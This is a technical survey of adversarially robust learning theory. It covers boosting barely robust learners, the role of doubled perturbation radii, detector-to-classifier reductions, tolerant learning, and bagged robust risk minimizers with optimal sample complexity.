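When β-RoBoost is used alone, the permitted natural error βε/2 shrinks with the target error ε, because no later step corrects a wrong answer. Blum and colleagues remove this dependence by using β-RoBoost only to reach a robust error of one third, which makes it a (1/3, 1/3) robust learner. α-Boost then reduces the robust error to ε, using each complete run of β-RoBoost as one call to a weakly robust learner.

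For a robust error of one third and a failure probability of one third, the theorem gives the following requirements:

- ln(6)/β calls per cascade
- natural error at most β/6
- failure probability at most β/(6 ln 6) per call

With β = 10%, that means 18 calls, a natural error of at most 1.7% and a failure probability of at most 0.9%. The uncovered share is at most 15.0% and wrong answers add at most 16.7%, so the robust error is at most 31.7%. α-Boost then takes the majority vote of several hundred such cascades, so later cascades can outvote earlier ones where those are wrong.

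Combining β-RoBoost with α-Boost allows a much higher natural error when the target robust error is small. To reach a robust error of 1% with β = 10%, β-RoBoost alone would need a natural error of at most 0.05%. With the combination, a natural error of 1.7% is low enough to reach this target or any lower one.

The combination's drawback is that it makes many more calls than β-RoBoost alone, which would need 53 to reach 1%. With 10,000 training examples, the version of α-Boost that Blum and colleagues analyse runs for 443 rounds of 18 calls each, a total of 7,974 even if every cascade succeeds on the first attempt. In general, the number of calls is the earlier bound for α-Boost multiplied by ln(6)/β. Apart from logarithms, the amount of data grows in proportion to m/(βε), much as for β-RoBoost alone, except that m is now the sample size for a fixed natural error of β/6.

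The value β/6 comes from choosing one third as the intermediate error. For any natural error below β/2, the bound ε′/β + (1 − β)^T falls below one half if T is large enough, and α-Boost can start from there. The method fails at β/2 because each classifier could be wrong on half of the examples it covers. A cascade could then be wrong on half of the data under every weighting, and voting could not improve on it.

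It is an open question whether another booster could work with a natural error that does not shrink with β. Blum and colleagues reduce this to a single case, asking whether one can reach a robust error of one third given a learner that is stable on a share β of any distribution and has natural error one third. They also ask whether one can lower such a learner's natural error without changing β. Montasser still listed both questions as open in 2023.

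### Unlabelled data and mixed radii

Most of the data can be unlabelled, because the filtering step ignores labels. In a variant called β-URoBoost, Blum and colleagues first train a classifier on m labelled examples to a natural error of at most βε/4, which is 0.25% in the example where β and ε are both 10%. This classifier does not need to be robust. It labels fresh examples, and β-RoBoost runs on those, so the method needs correct labels only for the original m examples. The barely robust learner must, however, tolerate a small share of wrong labels in its training data, which an ordinary barely robust learner does not have to do.

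The proof of this variant appears to have a gap. It assumes that the labelling classifier is as accurate on each filtered distribution as on the original one, but filtering can concentrate the classifier's mistakes. If all of its errors, 0.25% of the data, lie in the last 5% still uncovered, then one label in twenty is wrong in that round. Allowing for the worst case in every round would require a labelling classifier with a natural error lower by a factor of ln(2/ε), about three here, and a learner that tolerates more wrong labels.

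Blum and colleagues also suggest a cascade with several radii, for data on which no learner can make progress at the full radius in every round. The first classifier protects part of the data at radius γ, the second protects part of the remainder at γ/2, the third at γ/4, and so on. The guarantee then varies by example, and those covered by later classifiers are protected only against small perturbations.

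### Experiments with linear classifiers

The only experiments Blum and colleagues report use a linear support vector machine (SVM) as the barely robust learner. An SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to keep the examples far from it. When perturbations are measured by straight-line distance, an example is robustly correct at radius γ if it lies on the right side of the boundary and more than γ away from it. Both conditions are easy to check directly, so the experiments need neither attacks nor certificates.

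Blum and colleagues used two datasets. One is make_moons, a synthetic set of points that form two interlocking crescents. The other is MNIST, with the task changed to telling odd digits from even ones. The booster was meant to run until no training examples were left, and they report two rounds on each dataset.

| Dataset | Radius γ | Robust accuracy, one SVM | Robust accuracy, β-RoBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
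| make_moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The last row is the most interesting because a single SVM is robust on less than half of the data, while the cascade is robust on well over half. It also shows the largest gain, 22 percentage points, compared with 5 and 6 in the other rows.

That figure is probably too high. When the first SVM misclassifies an example that lies within γ of its boundary, the code for this run passes the example to the second SVM as if the first had abstained, and counts it as a success if the second SVM is robustly correct on it. But the adversary can push the example a further γ away from the boundary on the wrong side, where the first SVM is constant on the whole γ-ball and so gives its wrong answer. The reported accuracy could therefore be too high by up to the share of test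 images that the first SVM misclassifies within γ of its boundary.

The experiments also test less than the theorem covers. Blum and colleagues chose each radius smaller than the smallest distance between examples of different classes, whereas robust realizability requires that distance to be more than 2γ. They compared the cascade only with a single SVM. Two linear classifiers in sequence can form a boundary that one cannot, so some of the gain may come from a richer predictor rather than from anything specific to robustness. Two rounds are also little evidence of whether a learner can keep covering a fixed share of the remaining data for thirty rounds.

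Blum and colleagues propose a procedure for neural networks but did not test it. To get robustness at radius γ, one would train a network adversarially at radius 2γ, keep only the training examples on which it is not robust at 2γ, train a second network on those, and continue in the same way. They say it is crucial that each new network be robust on some of the examples on which the previous ones were not, and they leave the question of whether adversarial training achieves this to future experiments.

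## Why must the weak learner resist perturbations twice as large?

In a cascade, stability out to γ is not enough, because the adversary can push the input so close to the boundary that the selective classifier abstains. A later, less reliable classifier then gives the answer.

Blum and colleagues prove that when the learner is robust on less than half of the data, no booster, even one without selective classifiers, can in general succeed with stability only at γ. They also prove that requiring stability at 2γ excludes no solvable problem, because every problem with a strongly robust learner at γ also has a barely robust learner at 2γ.

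### Turning a strong learner into a barely robust one

The second result is Theorem 4 in the NeurIPS version (Theorem 6 in the preprint). It applies to problems with two labels and starts from a strongly robust learner for U with robust error ε below one quarter and failure probability δ. From this learner it constructs a new one that is stable on the doubled perturbation set for a fraction β = (1 − ε)/2 of the data, with natural error at most 2ε and failure probability at most 2δ.

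A classifier can be perfectly robust at radius γ but not stable around any example at 2γ. Let γ = 1, with all negative examples at 0 and all positive examples at 3. Suppose h outputs + at or above 1.5 and − below it. Then h is right from −1 to 1 and from 2 to 4, so its robust error is zero. At radius 2, the intervals run from −2 to 2 and from 1 to 5. Both contain the boundary at 1.5, so h is stable on neither. No classifier can be right and stable on both, because the intervals overlap. But moving the boundary to 0.5 makes the classifier stable around 3 at radius 2, and it is still right at 0.

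Blum and colleagues do the same for any perturbation sets by expanding the region with one label. They start with every input x̃ for which h answers + on x̃ itself and on all of U(x̃). The new classifier g₊ answers + on the doubled perturbation sets of these inputs and − everywhere else. In the example, h is stable with answer + from 2.5 upwards, and expanding that region by 2 puts the new boundary at 0.5.

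The proof first shows that g₊ agrees with h at every x around which h is stable. If h(x) = +, then x lies in its own doubled set, so g₊(x) = +. If h(x) = −, then g₊(x) could be + only if x shared a perturbation z with some x̃ around which h is stable and h(x̃) = +. Then h(z) would be both − and +, which is impossible.

So g₊ can be wrong on an unperturbed example only if h is unstable there, or stable but wrong. Blum and colleagues bound the probability of each case by ε, for a total of 2ε. If each x belongs to U(x), the bound could be ε, because both cases are then robust errors of h and no example falls under both.

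The classifier g₊ outputs + on the whole doubled set of every x around which h is stable with output +. The negative examples may all lose their stability, as the ones at 0 did. A second classifier, g₋, expands the negative label instead. Since h is stable on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data, and one of the two labels accounts for at least half of that fraction, the better of g₊ and g₋ is stable on at least (1 − ε)/2 of the data.

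The new learner decides which one to return by drawing fresh examples and counting h's answers on those where h is stable. The proof uses (64/9) ln(1/δ) such examples, or 22 for δ = 5%, which is too few when the labels are nearly balanced. If 51% of the stable examples are positive, a sample of 22 will contain more negatives than positives over a third of the time. The mistake makes little difference, because g₋ is stable on 49% of those examples instead of 51%. With more fresh examples, the learner can guarantee a β as close to (1 − ε)/2 as desired.

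### More than two labels

With more labels, the expansion still protects only one of them. The most common of |Y| labels accounts for at least 1/|Y| of the stable examples, so β falls to (1 − ε)/|Y|. For ε = 1%, β is 9.9% with ten labels and about 0.1% with a thousand.

No construction can avoid this loss in general. In one counterexample, each class has a single example, the classes are equally common, and every two examples are 3γ apart, which is possible in enough dimensions. Balls of radius γ around the examples do not overlap, so some classifier has zero robust error at that radius. Every two balls of radius 2γ overlap, so a classifier that is right on every example can be stable at 2γ around only one of them. Its robust fraction at 2γ is therefore at most 1/|Y|.

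This is also why requiring a share β at 2γ is much weaker than requiring strong robustness at 2γ. Strong robustness at 2γ requires examples of different classes to be more than 4γ apart, while the barely robust definition assumes only that they are more than 2γ apart.

### The equivalence

Combined with β-RoBoost, the expansion shows that a class is strongly robustly learnable for U if and only if it is barely robustly learnable for the doubled perturbation set. A strong learner yields a barely robust learner accurate enough to boost when the strong learner's robust error ε is small enough. At ε = 4%, the barely robust learner has β = 48% and a natural error of 8%, which is exactly the β/6 limit for β-RoBoost followed by α-Boost. With ten classes, ε must be about 0.83% or less.

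The equivalence also shows that stability at the doubled radius can be boosted. A learner that is stable at 2γ on 1% of any distribution and has natural error of at most a sixth of a percent can be boosted into a strongly robust learner at γ. Expansion then turns that into a learner that is stable at 2γ on nearly half of the data.

The expansion starts from a strong learner, so it does not help anyone find a weak one. Its output also takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Computing g₊ at x requires searching the doubled set for a point around which h is stable with answer +, which is hard when h is a neural network. Blum and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of learning are equivalent computationally as well as in principle. They extend the equivalence to problems that are not robustly realizable by using the earlier reduction by Montasser and colleagues, but that reduction needs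 more than black-box calls.

"Twice as large" is literally true for balls. It also holds whenever the adversary adds a vector from a fixed symmetric set B, since the doubled set then allows two such additions. Blum and colleagues know of no example in which the doubled set is much larger than U(x), but one is easy to construct if size means the number of members. If the adversary's only possible change is to replace any of a thousand photographs with the same blurred image, then U(x) has two members for each photograph x, the photograph itself and the blurred image, while the doubled set contains all thousand photographs.

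### Why stability at γ is not enough

Theorem 6 (Theorem 8 in the preprint) shows that a learner can have zero natural error and be stable on U(x) for half of the data, on a problem that no learner can solve robustly. The inputs form columns of three points, (n, 1), (n, 0) and (n, −1), for each positive integer n. The adversary can change either outer point into the middle one, and the middle one into either outer point.

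Every classifier in the class labels (n, 1) as + and (n, −1) as −. At the middle point (n, 0), it gives the n-th label in an infinite sequence of + and − labels, and the class contains one classifier for each possible sequence. One of these classifiers gives the correct labels, but the learner is not told which.

Robust realizability limits which points can occur in the data. If the true flip for column n is +, then (n, −1) cannot occur, because the adversary could change it to (n, 0), where the true classifier outputs +. Nor can (n, 0) occur, because its perturbation set contains points with both labels. So the only point in column n that can occur is (n, 1) if the flip is +, or (n, −1) if it is −.

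A learner can ignore the data, flip its own coins and return the classifier that matches them. This classifier has zero natural error, because every classifier in the class is right on the outer points. It is stable on an example from column n exactly when the learner's flip for that column matches the true one, which happens half the time.

No learner can do better than chance on columns it has not seen, because the training data contain no information about their flips. The adversary presents (n, 0), which could have come from either (n, 1) or (n, −1), so any answer a predictor gives is wrong with probability one half. This is also true of votes and cascades, so calling the learner more often does not help. With 10,000 training examples from a million equally common columns, at least 99% of the columns are unseen, and the expected robust error is at least 49.5%. Adding columns brings it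 as close to 50% as desired.

Such guesses cause no natural error at radius γ, but they do at 2γ, where the classifier must be stable on the doubled set. The doubled set of (n, 1) is the entire column, including (n, −1). To be stable on an unseen column, a classifier must therefore give all three points the same label, and half of these guesses will be wrong on the unperturbed example.

No radius between γ and 2γ would be enough either. If the columns are far apart, the perturbation sets are balls of radius γ = 1, and the outer points of a column are 2 apart. For any radius of at least 1 but less than 2, the ball around (n, 1) contains only (n, 1) and (n, 0). The coin-flipping learner is therefore as stable at 1.99γ as at γ.

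### Robust shattering dimension

Blum and colleagues prove that the class is not robustly learnable by using a measure that Montasser and colleagues introduced in 2019. Points z₁, …, z_k are robustly shattered if two conditions hold:

- Each zᵢ is a possible perturbation of two inputs, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻.
- For every way of assigning + or − to the k points, some classifier in the class gives the assigned label everywhere on U(xᵢ⁺) if zᵢ is assigned +, and everywhere on U(xᵢ⁻) if it is assigned −.

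The robust shattering dimension is the largest k for which such points exist. By the coin-flip argument, strong robust learning is possible only if this dimension is finite. If k is much larger than the number of training examples, the learner doesn't know most of the k labels, and the adversary can present the zᵢ instead of the inputs that would reveal them.

In the example, the class robustly shatters the middle points of any number of columns, so the dimension is infinite. Its ordinary VC dimension is also infinite, so the example does not contradict the theorem that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable.

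### On average or with high probability

Theorem 6 states that β = 1/2, but its proof does not quite establish this in either the conference supplement or the preprint, which give the same proof. The proof shows that the coin-flipping learner is stable on half of the data on average over its flips. The definition of a barely robust learner requires stability on at least a β fraction of the data with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution. If all the data lie in one column, this learner is stable on everything or on nothing, each with probability one half. In general, the proof supports the theorem only when δ is at least one half.

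A learner that remembers the columns it has seen and flips coins only for the rest closes most of the gap. After 100,000 examples, each unseen column almost certainly holds less than 0.02% of the data. The flips then average out, and the learner is stable on at least 47% of the data with probability above 99.9%. With enough examples, it can reach any β below one half with any desired confidence.

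No learner with natural error zero can guarantee a stable share of exactly one half in this example. If the data are spread evenly over very many columns, the stable share falls just below one half about as often as just above it. The counterexample therefore covers every β below one half. α-Boost already handles every β above one half when the natural error is zero, so the two results leave only β equal to one half uncovered.

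### How much natural error is too much

A variant of the same example appears to answer whether a booster could work with a natural error of 1/3 instead of an error below β/2, which Blum and colleagues left open.

Suppose the learner again remembers the columns it has seen. For each unseen column, with probability slightly above β, it labels all three points with a single coin flip. In the other unseen columns, it flips a coin only for the middle point. With enough data, this learner is stable on the doubled set for at least a β share of examples, and its natural error is barely above β/2. But the class is not robustly learnable, so no booster can use this learner to get a robust error below one half.

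With β = 10%, a natural error just above 5% can make boosting impossible, while any fixed value below 5% is low enough. A learner with 5% natural error also meets the weaker requirement of one third, so the answer to the question is no. The answer is also no to the related question of whether one can always lower the natural error while keeping β fixed, because the existing method could boost a learner whose natural error had been lowered well below β/2.

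### Detecting perturbations at twice the distance

A factor of two also appears in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), which converts a detector robust at distance 2γ into a classifier without a reject option that is robust at distance γ. A detector here is a classifier that may reject an input. It is robust on x at distance 2γ if it labels x itself correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every point within 2γ of x.

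The new classifier runs the detector on the input z it receives. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches for any point within γ of z that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. Such a point exists because the detector accepts the original input x, which is within γ of z. Any accepted point within γ of z is within 2γ of x, so its label is correct. An error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect for the same geometric reason.

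The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at γ can be made selective by having it reject any input if its answer changes within γ of that input. When the perturbation sets are balls, this is exactly the selective classifier in the cascade. If x and z are at most 2γ apart, their midpoint is within γ of both. The classifier is right at the midpoint because it is robust around x, so if its answer is constant within γ of z, its answer at z is right.

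Tramèr states this direction for every metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between two inputs. One exists under straight-line distance but may not exist when distance is the number of changed characters, since no string is halfway between two strings that differ in one character.

This reverse construction shows what stability at γ guarantees in a cascade. If a classifier is right and stable at γ around x, its selective version may abstain on inputs within 2γ of x, but it will not give a wrong answer. A detector can reject an input when the selective classifier abstains, but a cascade passes it on to another classifier, which may be wrong.

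Tramèr's reduction turns a detector that is robust on 10% of the data into a classifier that is robust on 10% of the data, so it does no boosting. It needs no further training examples, but its search at prediction time is in general intractable for a neural network.

Its main use is to check published claims. Of 14 detectors, 12 had reported results that would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, the reported robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at a straight-line distance of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

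The factor of two fit the results well for certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proved. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% when each could change by up to 8/255, twice as much.

### Competing with the best classifier on a larger ball

Tolerant robust learning uses a larger radius in the standard of comparison. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, point out that nobody knows exactly which radius an image classifier should withstand, so there is little reason to match the best possible result at one exact radius. For a tolerance τ > 0, their learner has to satisfy

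robust error at radius γ ≤ lowest robust error in the class at radius (1 + τ)γ + ε.

At τ = 1, the larger radius is 2γ. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) describes the setting of Blum and colleagues as related to this case, but the assumptions differ. If some classifier has zero robust error at 2γ, examples of different classes must be more than 4γ apart. Blum and colleagues assume only that some classifier has zero robust error at γ, and they require a weak learner to be partially stable at 2γ.

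The extra radius lets the learner smooth out small regions of error. In the 2025 algorithm, a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) finds a classifier h with no errors within (1 + τ)γ of any training example. The final predictor classifies an input z by taking the majority of h's answers over the ball of radius τγ around z. If z is within γ of the original x, this ball lies entirely inside the ball of radius (1 + τ)γ around x. The majority is wrong only if h is wrong on at least half of the ball around z.

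With τ = 1 and ten dimensions, the small ball fills 1/1,024 of the large one, so h must be wrong on at least 1/2,048 of the large ball to cause an error. It is therefore enough to control h on a finite set of test points in each large ball, chosen so that any error region that large contains at least one of them. The amount of training data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of test points, and so roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

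The first algorithm from 2022 replaced the RERM with ordinary training on randomly perturbed examples, but the amount of data it needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the input space. A second algorithm from the same work avoided this growth but relied on a complicated compression scheme. All three bounds are linear in the VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best bound known at the time without tolerance could be exponential in d.

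Proper learners are not always sufficient, even with tolerance. Ashtiani and colleagues construct classes with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the perturbation sets are balls in ordinary space. The 2025 predictor is improper only because of the final smoothing.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, has since shown that tolerance isn't needed to keep the amount of data low. For fixed δ, he proves a sample complexity bound proportional to d/ε that requires no larger radius and doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs. His algorithm doesn't need the doubled perturbation set because it starts from an RERM for a class of finite VC dimension rather than from a barely robust learner.

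## Is boosting necessary, or would one model or a simple vote do?

A simple majority vote is enough if an exact robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) trains every voter. Two preprints from August and September 2026 prove that such a vote needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. A single model is not always enough, even when an exact RERM trains it, no matter how much data is available. Boosting is still needed when the learner makes robust errors on its own training examples, as a weakly or barely robust learner may.

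### A class that no single model can learn robustly

Montasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 to prove that single models can fail. A small version has thirty points whose perturbation sets do not overlap, and the correct label is always +. Each classifier has ten of the thirty points as weak spots. It outputs − at exactly one input in each weak spot's perturbation set and + everywhere else. There is one classifier for every choice of ten weak spots, or 30,045,015 in all, and no two output − at the same input.

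All these classifiers are right on the thirty points, but each is robustly wrong on ten of them. The class has a VC dimension of only 1. Shattering two inputs would require one classifier that answers − on both and another that answers − on only the first, but at most one classifier answers − at any input.

Suppose the data come from twenty of the thirty points, all equally likely. The problem is robustly realizable, because the classifier whose weak spots are the other ten points has zero robust error. An RERM trained on ten examples avoids weak spots on those examples, so its ten weak spots lie among the points missing from the training set. At least half of those missing points can occur in the data, but the training set doesn't show which ones. On average, at least five of the twenty points are therefore weak spots, so the average robust error is at least 25%. No other proper learner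 can do better, because every classifier in the class has ten weak spots among the thirty points.

More data would solve this small version, but the same construction works with 3m points against a learner that sees m examples. Montasser and colleagues combine the versions for every m into one class that still has VC dimension 1. For any number of training examples, there is a distribution on which a proper learner has an average robust error of at least 25%.

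The right answer is simply + everywhere, but no classifier in the class gives it. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the small version does, because at most one of them answers − at each input.

The construction requires very large perturbation sets. In the small version, each point is a weak spot of 10,015,005 classifiers, and each of them must output − on a different input in that point's perturbation set. If every perturbation set has at most k members, a single RERM is enough, given on the order of d·log(k)/ε examples, ignoring further logarithms. Montasser credits this bound to later work by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. The factor log k can still be large. For example, if each pixel of a 784-pixel digit can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, k is 3⁷⁸⁴ and log₂ k is about 1,243.

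### Why breakable models can form a robust vote

To fool a single model, an adversary needs a perturbation at which that model is wrong. To fool a vote, it needs one perturbation at which half of the models are wrong together. Write f_S for the classifier that the RERM returns from a random training set S of n examples. The difference is between these two quantities:

Single model: the average, over (x, y) and S, of max { 1 if f_S(z) ≠ y, otherwise 0 : z in U(x) }

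Many models: the average, over (x, y), of max { Pr_S[ f_S(z) ≠ y ] : z in U(x) }

The first quantity is the average robust error of one RERM, where the adversary sees f_S and then picks z. In the second, the adversary must pick one z for each example to use against the classifiers from all possible training sets. This swaps the order of the supremum over z and the expectation over S. The first quantity can stay above 25% for any n, as in the class above. Montasser proves that the second is at most of order (d/n)·log(n/d), whatever the perturbation sets are.

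His proof turns the robust problem into an ordinary one. It fixes one perturbation φ(x) for each x before the training set is drawn, then replaces every x with φ(x). The RERM classifies the whole perturbation set of every training example correctly, including φ(x). The class still has VC dimension at most d on the replaced inputs. Ordinary learning theory therefore limits the RERM's average error at φ(x) to order (d/n)·log(n/d).

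This holds for every choice of φ, including the one that sends each x to the perturbation at which the largest share of RERMs are wrong. That choice depends on the distribution and the RERM, but not on the training set S. Against a single model, the adversary can choose φ after seeing S, so the argument does not apply.

If the second quantity is 5%, at most 10% of examples can have a perturbation at which half of the RERMs are wrong. A vote over RERMs from many independent training sets would therefore have a robust error of at most 10%. But a learner has only one training set, and collecting a new one for every voter would multiply the data needed.

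### Voting over bootstrap samples

Montasser's algorithm resamples the one training set instead. This is bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 for ordinary learning. Each of the N voters comes from three steps:

1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run the RERM on the draws.

The predictor is the majority vote. If N is of order d* + log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust error is at most

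O( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

For a fixed δ, the data needed is thus of order d/ε. The 2019 boosted vote, analyzed by compression, needed order d·d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the class whose classifiers each output one of 1,024 bits, the factor multiplying 1/ε falls from 10,240 to 10.

With resampling, unlike with fresh training sets, the same bad classifier might come back from most of the samples, because the RERM can break ties in any way. Montasser rules this out with a leave-one-out argument. One of n examples, (x, y), is set aside, and the vote is taken over all bootstrap samples of the rest. If some z in U(x) fools this vote, then at least half of the RERMs trained without (x, y) are wrong at z.

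Among bootstrap samples of n − 1 draws from all n examples, at least 1/e, or 37%, miss (x, y). So at least 18% of all these samples give an RERM that is wrong at z. By the exchange argument, applied to the n examples as if they were the whole distribution, this can be true for only order d of the examples, so only order d are vulnerable when left out. (A sharper version of the ordinary bound removes the logarithm.) A left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the average robust error on new data is of order d/n.

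Choosing t at random in step 1 turns this average into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. A vote over all bootstrap samples is too large to compute, so the method randomly selects on the order of d* voters instead, as in the thinning step of the 2019 proof.

### Keeping each example with probability one half

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently reached the same bound with a different sampling scheme and a shorter proof. Its method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability one half and runs the RERM on the resulting subset. The exact form takes the majority vote of the classifiers trained on all 2^m subsets of the m examples.

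They prove that if some classifier in the class has no robust errors on m examples, at most 60d of those examples are vulnerable when left out. Example i is vulnerable if binomial bagging on the other m − 1 examples produces a vote that is not robustly correct on i. Let q be the number of vulnerable examples, and for each one let zᵢ be a perturbation of it that the vote misclassifies. Let h_A be the RERM's classifier trained on a subset A of the m examples. The proof relies on the fact that h_A can be wrong at zᵢ only if A omits example i, because the RERM is right on the whole perturbation set of every example it trains on.

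The first step counts errors. Half of all subsets omit example i. At least half of those give a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ, since the vote was wrong there. So for each i, at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. On average over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q perturbations. It follows that at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them. With a smaller share, the average would be below

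q/5 + (1/16)·(4q/5) = q/4.

The second step counts patterns of errors. By a standard lemma (Sauer–Shelah–Perles), a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, if q is at least d. So among the subsets with q/5 or more errors, some single pattern must come from at least a share 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all 2^m subsets. But every subset that produces this pattern omits all the examples on which the pattern has an error, and there are at least q/5 of those. Only a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets, at most, can do that. Therefore

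2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality is false. It stays false for larger q because the left side grows faster with q than the right. Hence q is less than 60d. The constant 60 is loose, because for large d the same inequality gives a bound of about 33d.

With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, at most 600 are vulnerable. Leaving out a random one gives 9,999 training examples and a fresh test example, so the average robust error is at most 6%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the method on the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1 and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If the vote is wrong at some z, at least half of the classifiers are wrong there, so the vote's robust error is at most twice their average.

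The exact method needs 2^m RERM calls, but random subsets can replace the full list. Hanneke and Shaeiri use on the order of d* + log(m/δ) random subsets for each t. Because t takes about 3m/4 values, their method makes far more calls than Montasser's algorithm, which draws a random t for each voter.

The upper bound is fairly safe to rely on, because its two proofs are independent and use different methods, and anyone can check the counting argument by hand. However, both preprints are recent, and Montasser discloses that he used ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several of the ideas and proofs.

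It is also the best possible of its kind, because even in ordinary learning, the special case where U(x) contains only x, the worst distributions require order d/ε examples. In the worst case, then, robustness requires at most a constant factor more data, but a particular distribution can need more than that. Montasser and colleagues cite an example by Schmidt and others in which the data form two round clouds in p dimensions. Ordinary accuracy there takes a fixed number of examples, while robust accuracy takes at least order √p/log p. The two results are compatible because linear classifiers in p dimensions have VC dimension p + 1. Without an adversary, the clouds are much easier to learn than the worst case, and an adversary removes part of that advantage.

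### When no classifier is perfectly robust

Without robust realizability, the target is the lowest robust error in the class, R*. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting. Here the two preprints differ, and Montasser's learner goes back to boosting. It reuses the 2019 method, which runs α-Boost on the largest robustly realizable part of the training set, but with a bagged vote of robust error one third as the weakly robust learner. The final predictor is a majority vote of majority votes, and it takes order d*·(log n + log(1/δ)) calls. Its robust error exceeds R* by at most order

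√( (d·log²n + log(1/δ)) / n ).

With 10,000 examples, log²n is about 85, so the logarithms cost a good deal of data.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid both the boosting and the logarithms. They score each input by the share of RERMs that answer +, and use held-out data to learn how high the score must be for the predictor to answer +. A fixed threshold of one half, which amounts to a majority vote, would be too crude. Suppose the adversary picks the perturbation with the worst score for each example, and on average 10% of the RERMs are wrong on these perturbations. In the worst case, exactly half of the RERMs are wrong on a fifth of the examples and none are wrong on the rest, so a majority vote could have a robust error of 20%.

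A learned threshold does better, by an averaging argument. Suppose an adversary can perturb an example so that a share p of the RERMs are wrong on it. The adversary can then cause an error on that example for a share p of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The robust error averaged over all thresholds is the average of p over examples, which is 10% here, so at least one threshold has a robust error no higher than that.

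It remains to show that the average of p is close to R*. On the examples that a subset keeps, the RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier in the class would on the same examples. For the omitted examples, the proof again fixes one perturbation each. A standard bound for classes of VC dimension d then limits how much more often the RERMs can be wrong at the omitted examples' perturbations than at those of the kept ones. With D = d + log(1/δ), the final result is

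robust error ≤ R* + C·( √(R*·D/m) + D/m )

for some constant C. The amount of data needed for an excess error of ε is of order D/ε² in general, but it is smaller when R* is small. For example, if D/m is 0.1% and R* is 1%, the two terms in the bracket add up to 0.42%, whereas √(D/m) alone would be 3.2%. These bounds also match ordinary learning. They apply to the exact score, which averages over every subset, so this learner is a proof that the data suffice rather than something to run.

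### When one model is enough

For some classes, a single member of the class can replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a measure called the projection number. It is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite list of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with the list's majority vote on every input where fewer than 1/k of the list disagree with that vote.

Threshold classifiers on a line have projection number 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is equivalent to the median threshold. The class that no proper learner can learn has an infinite projection number. When many of its classifiers from the same version vote, only a tiny share disagrees with the majority at any input, but every classifier in the class has weak spots where it disagrees with that majority.

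If the projection number k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri run binomial bagging and replace the vote with a member that agrees with it in this sense. Suppose that member is wrong at a perturbation of a left-out example. Then at least a share 1/k of the RERMs trained without the example must be wrong there as well, and the same counting proof applies with 1/k in place of one half. The result is a single classifier with robust error

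O( (k·d·log k + log(1/δ)) / m ).

So one model can be enough, but even here the method trains many others to find it. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the classes of functions that neural networks compute have a gap between proper and improper learners.

### How many models a vote needs

Montasser cites recent proofs that, in ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ordinary risk minimizers trained on separate data has the best possible dependence on the amount of data. Robust learning can require far more than three models. Montasser proves that a learner that makes only d* − 1 calls to an RERM can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many training examples it has.

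The idea is easiest to see for d = 1, where his construction has d* = 3 and the claim is that two calls are not enough. The class contains a very large number of classifiers f₁, f₂, f₃, and so on. At each input, all of them give the same answer, with at most one exception. Suppose the two calls return f₁ and f₂. Consider an input u at which everyone answers + except f₁, and an input v at which everyone answers − except f₂:

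| | f₁ | f₂ | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input u | − | + | + |
| Input v | − | + | − |

Each of the learner's two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, gives the same answer at u as at v, but the correct label is + at u and − at v. To leave the learner no other way to tell u from v, Montasser includes many scrambled copies of the whole set of inputs, most of which never appear in the training data. The adversary shows the learner an unseen copy of u when the true label is + and of v when it is −. Any predictor, however it combines f₁ and f₂, is then wrong about half the time.

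A third classifier solves the problem, because at most one of the three is wrong at any perturbation. Each classifier alone still has a robust error of about 99.97%, unless it happens to be the perfect one. For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can be wrong at the same input, so the learner needs d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 different classifiers to outvote them.

The lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through the RERM, and the hard class depends on the number of training examples. It is also a worst-case bound over classes. For networks of threshold units, as for linear classifiers, d* is at most polynomial in d.

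### Starting from a learner with no robustness

So far, the learner has been able to find a classifier that is right on entire perturbation sets. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, start instead from an ordinary learner, which offers only low natural error, and boost it to build a substitute for the RERM.

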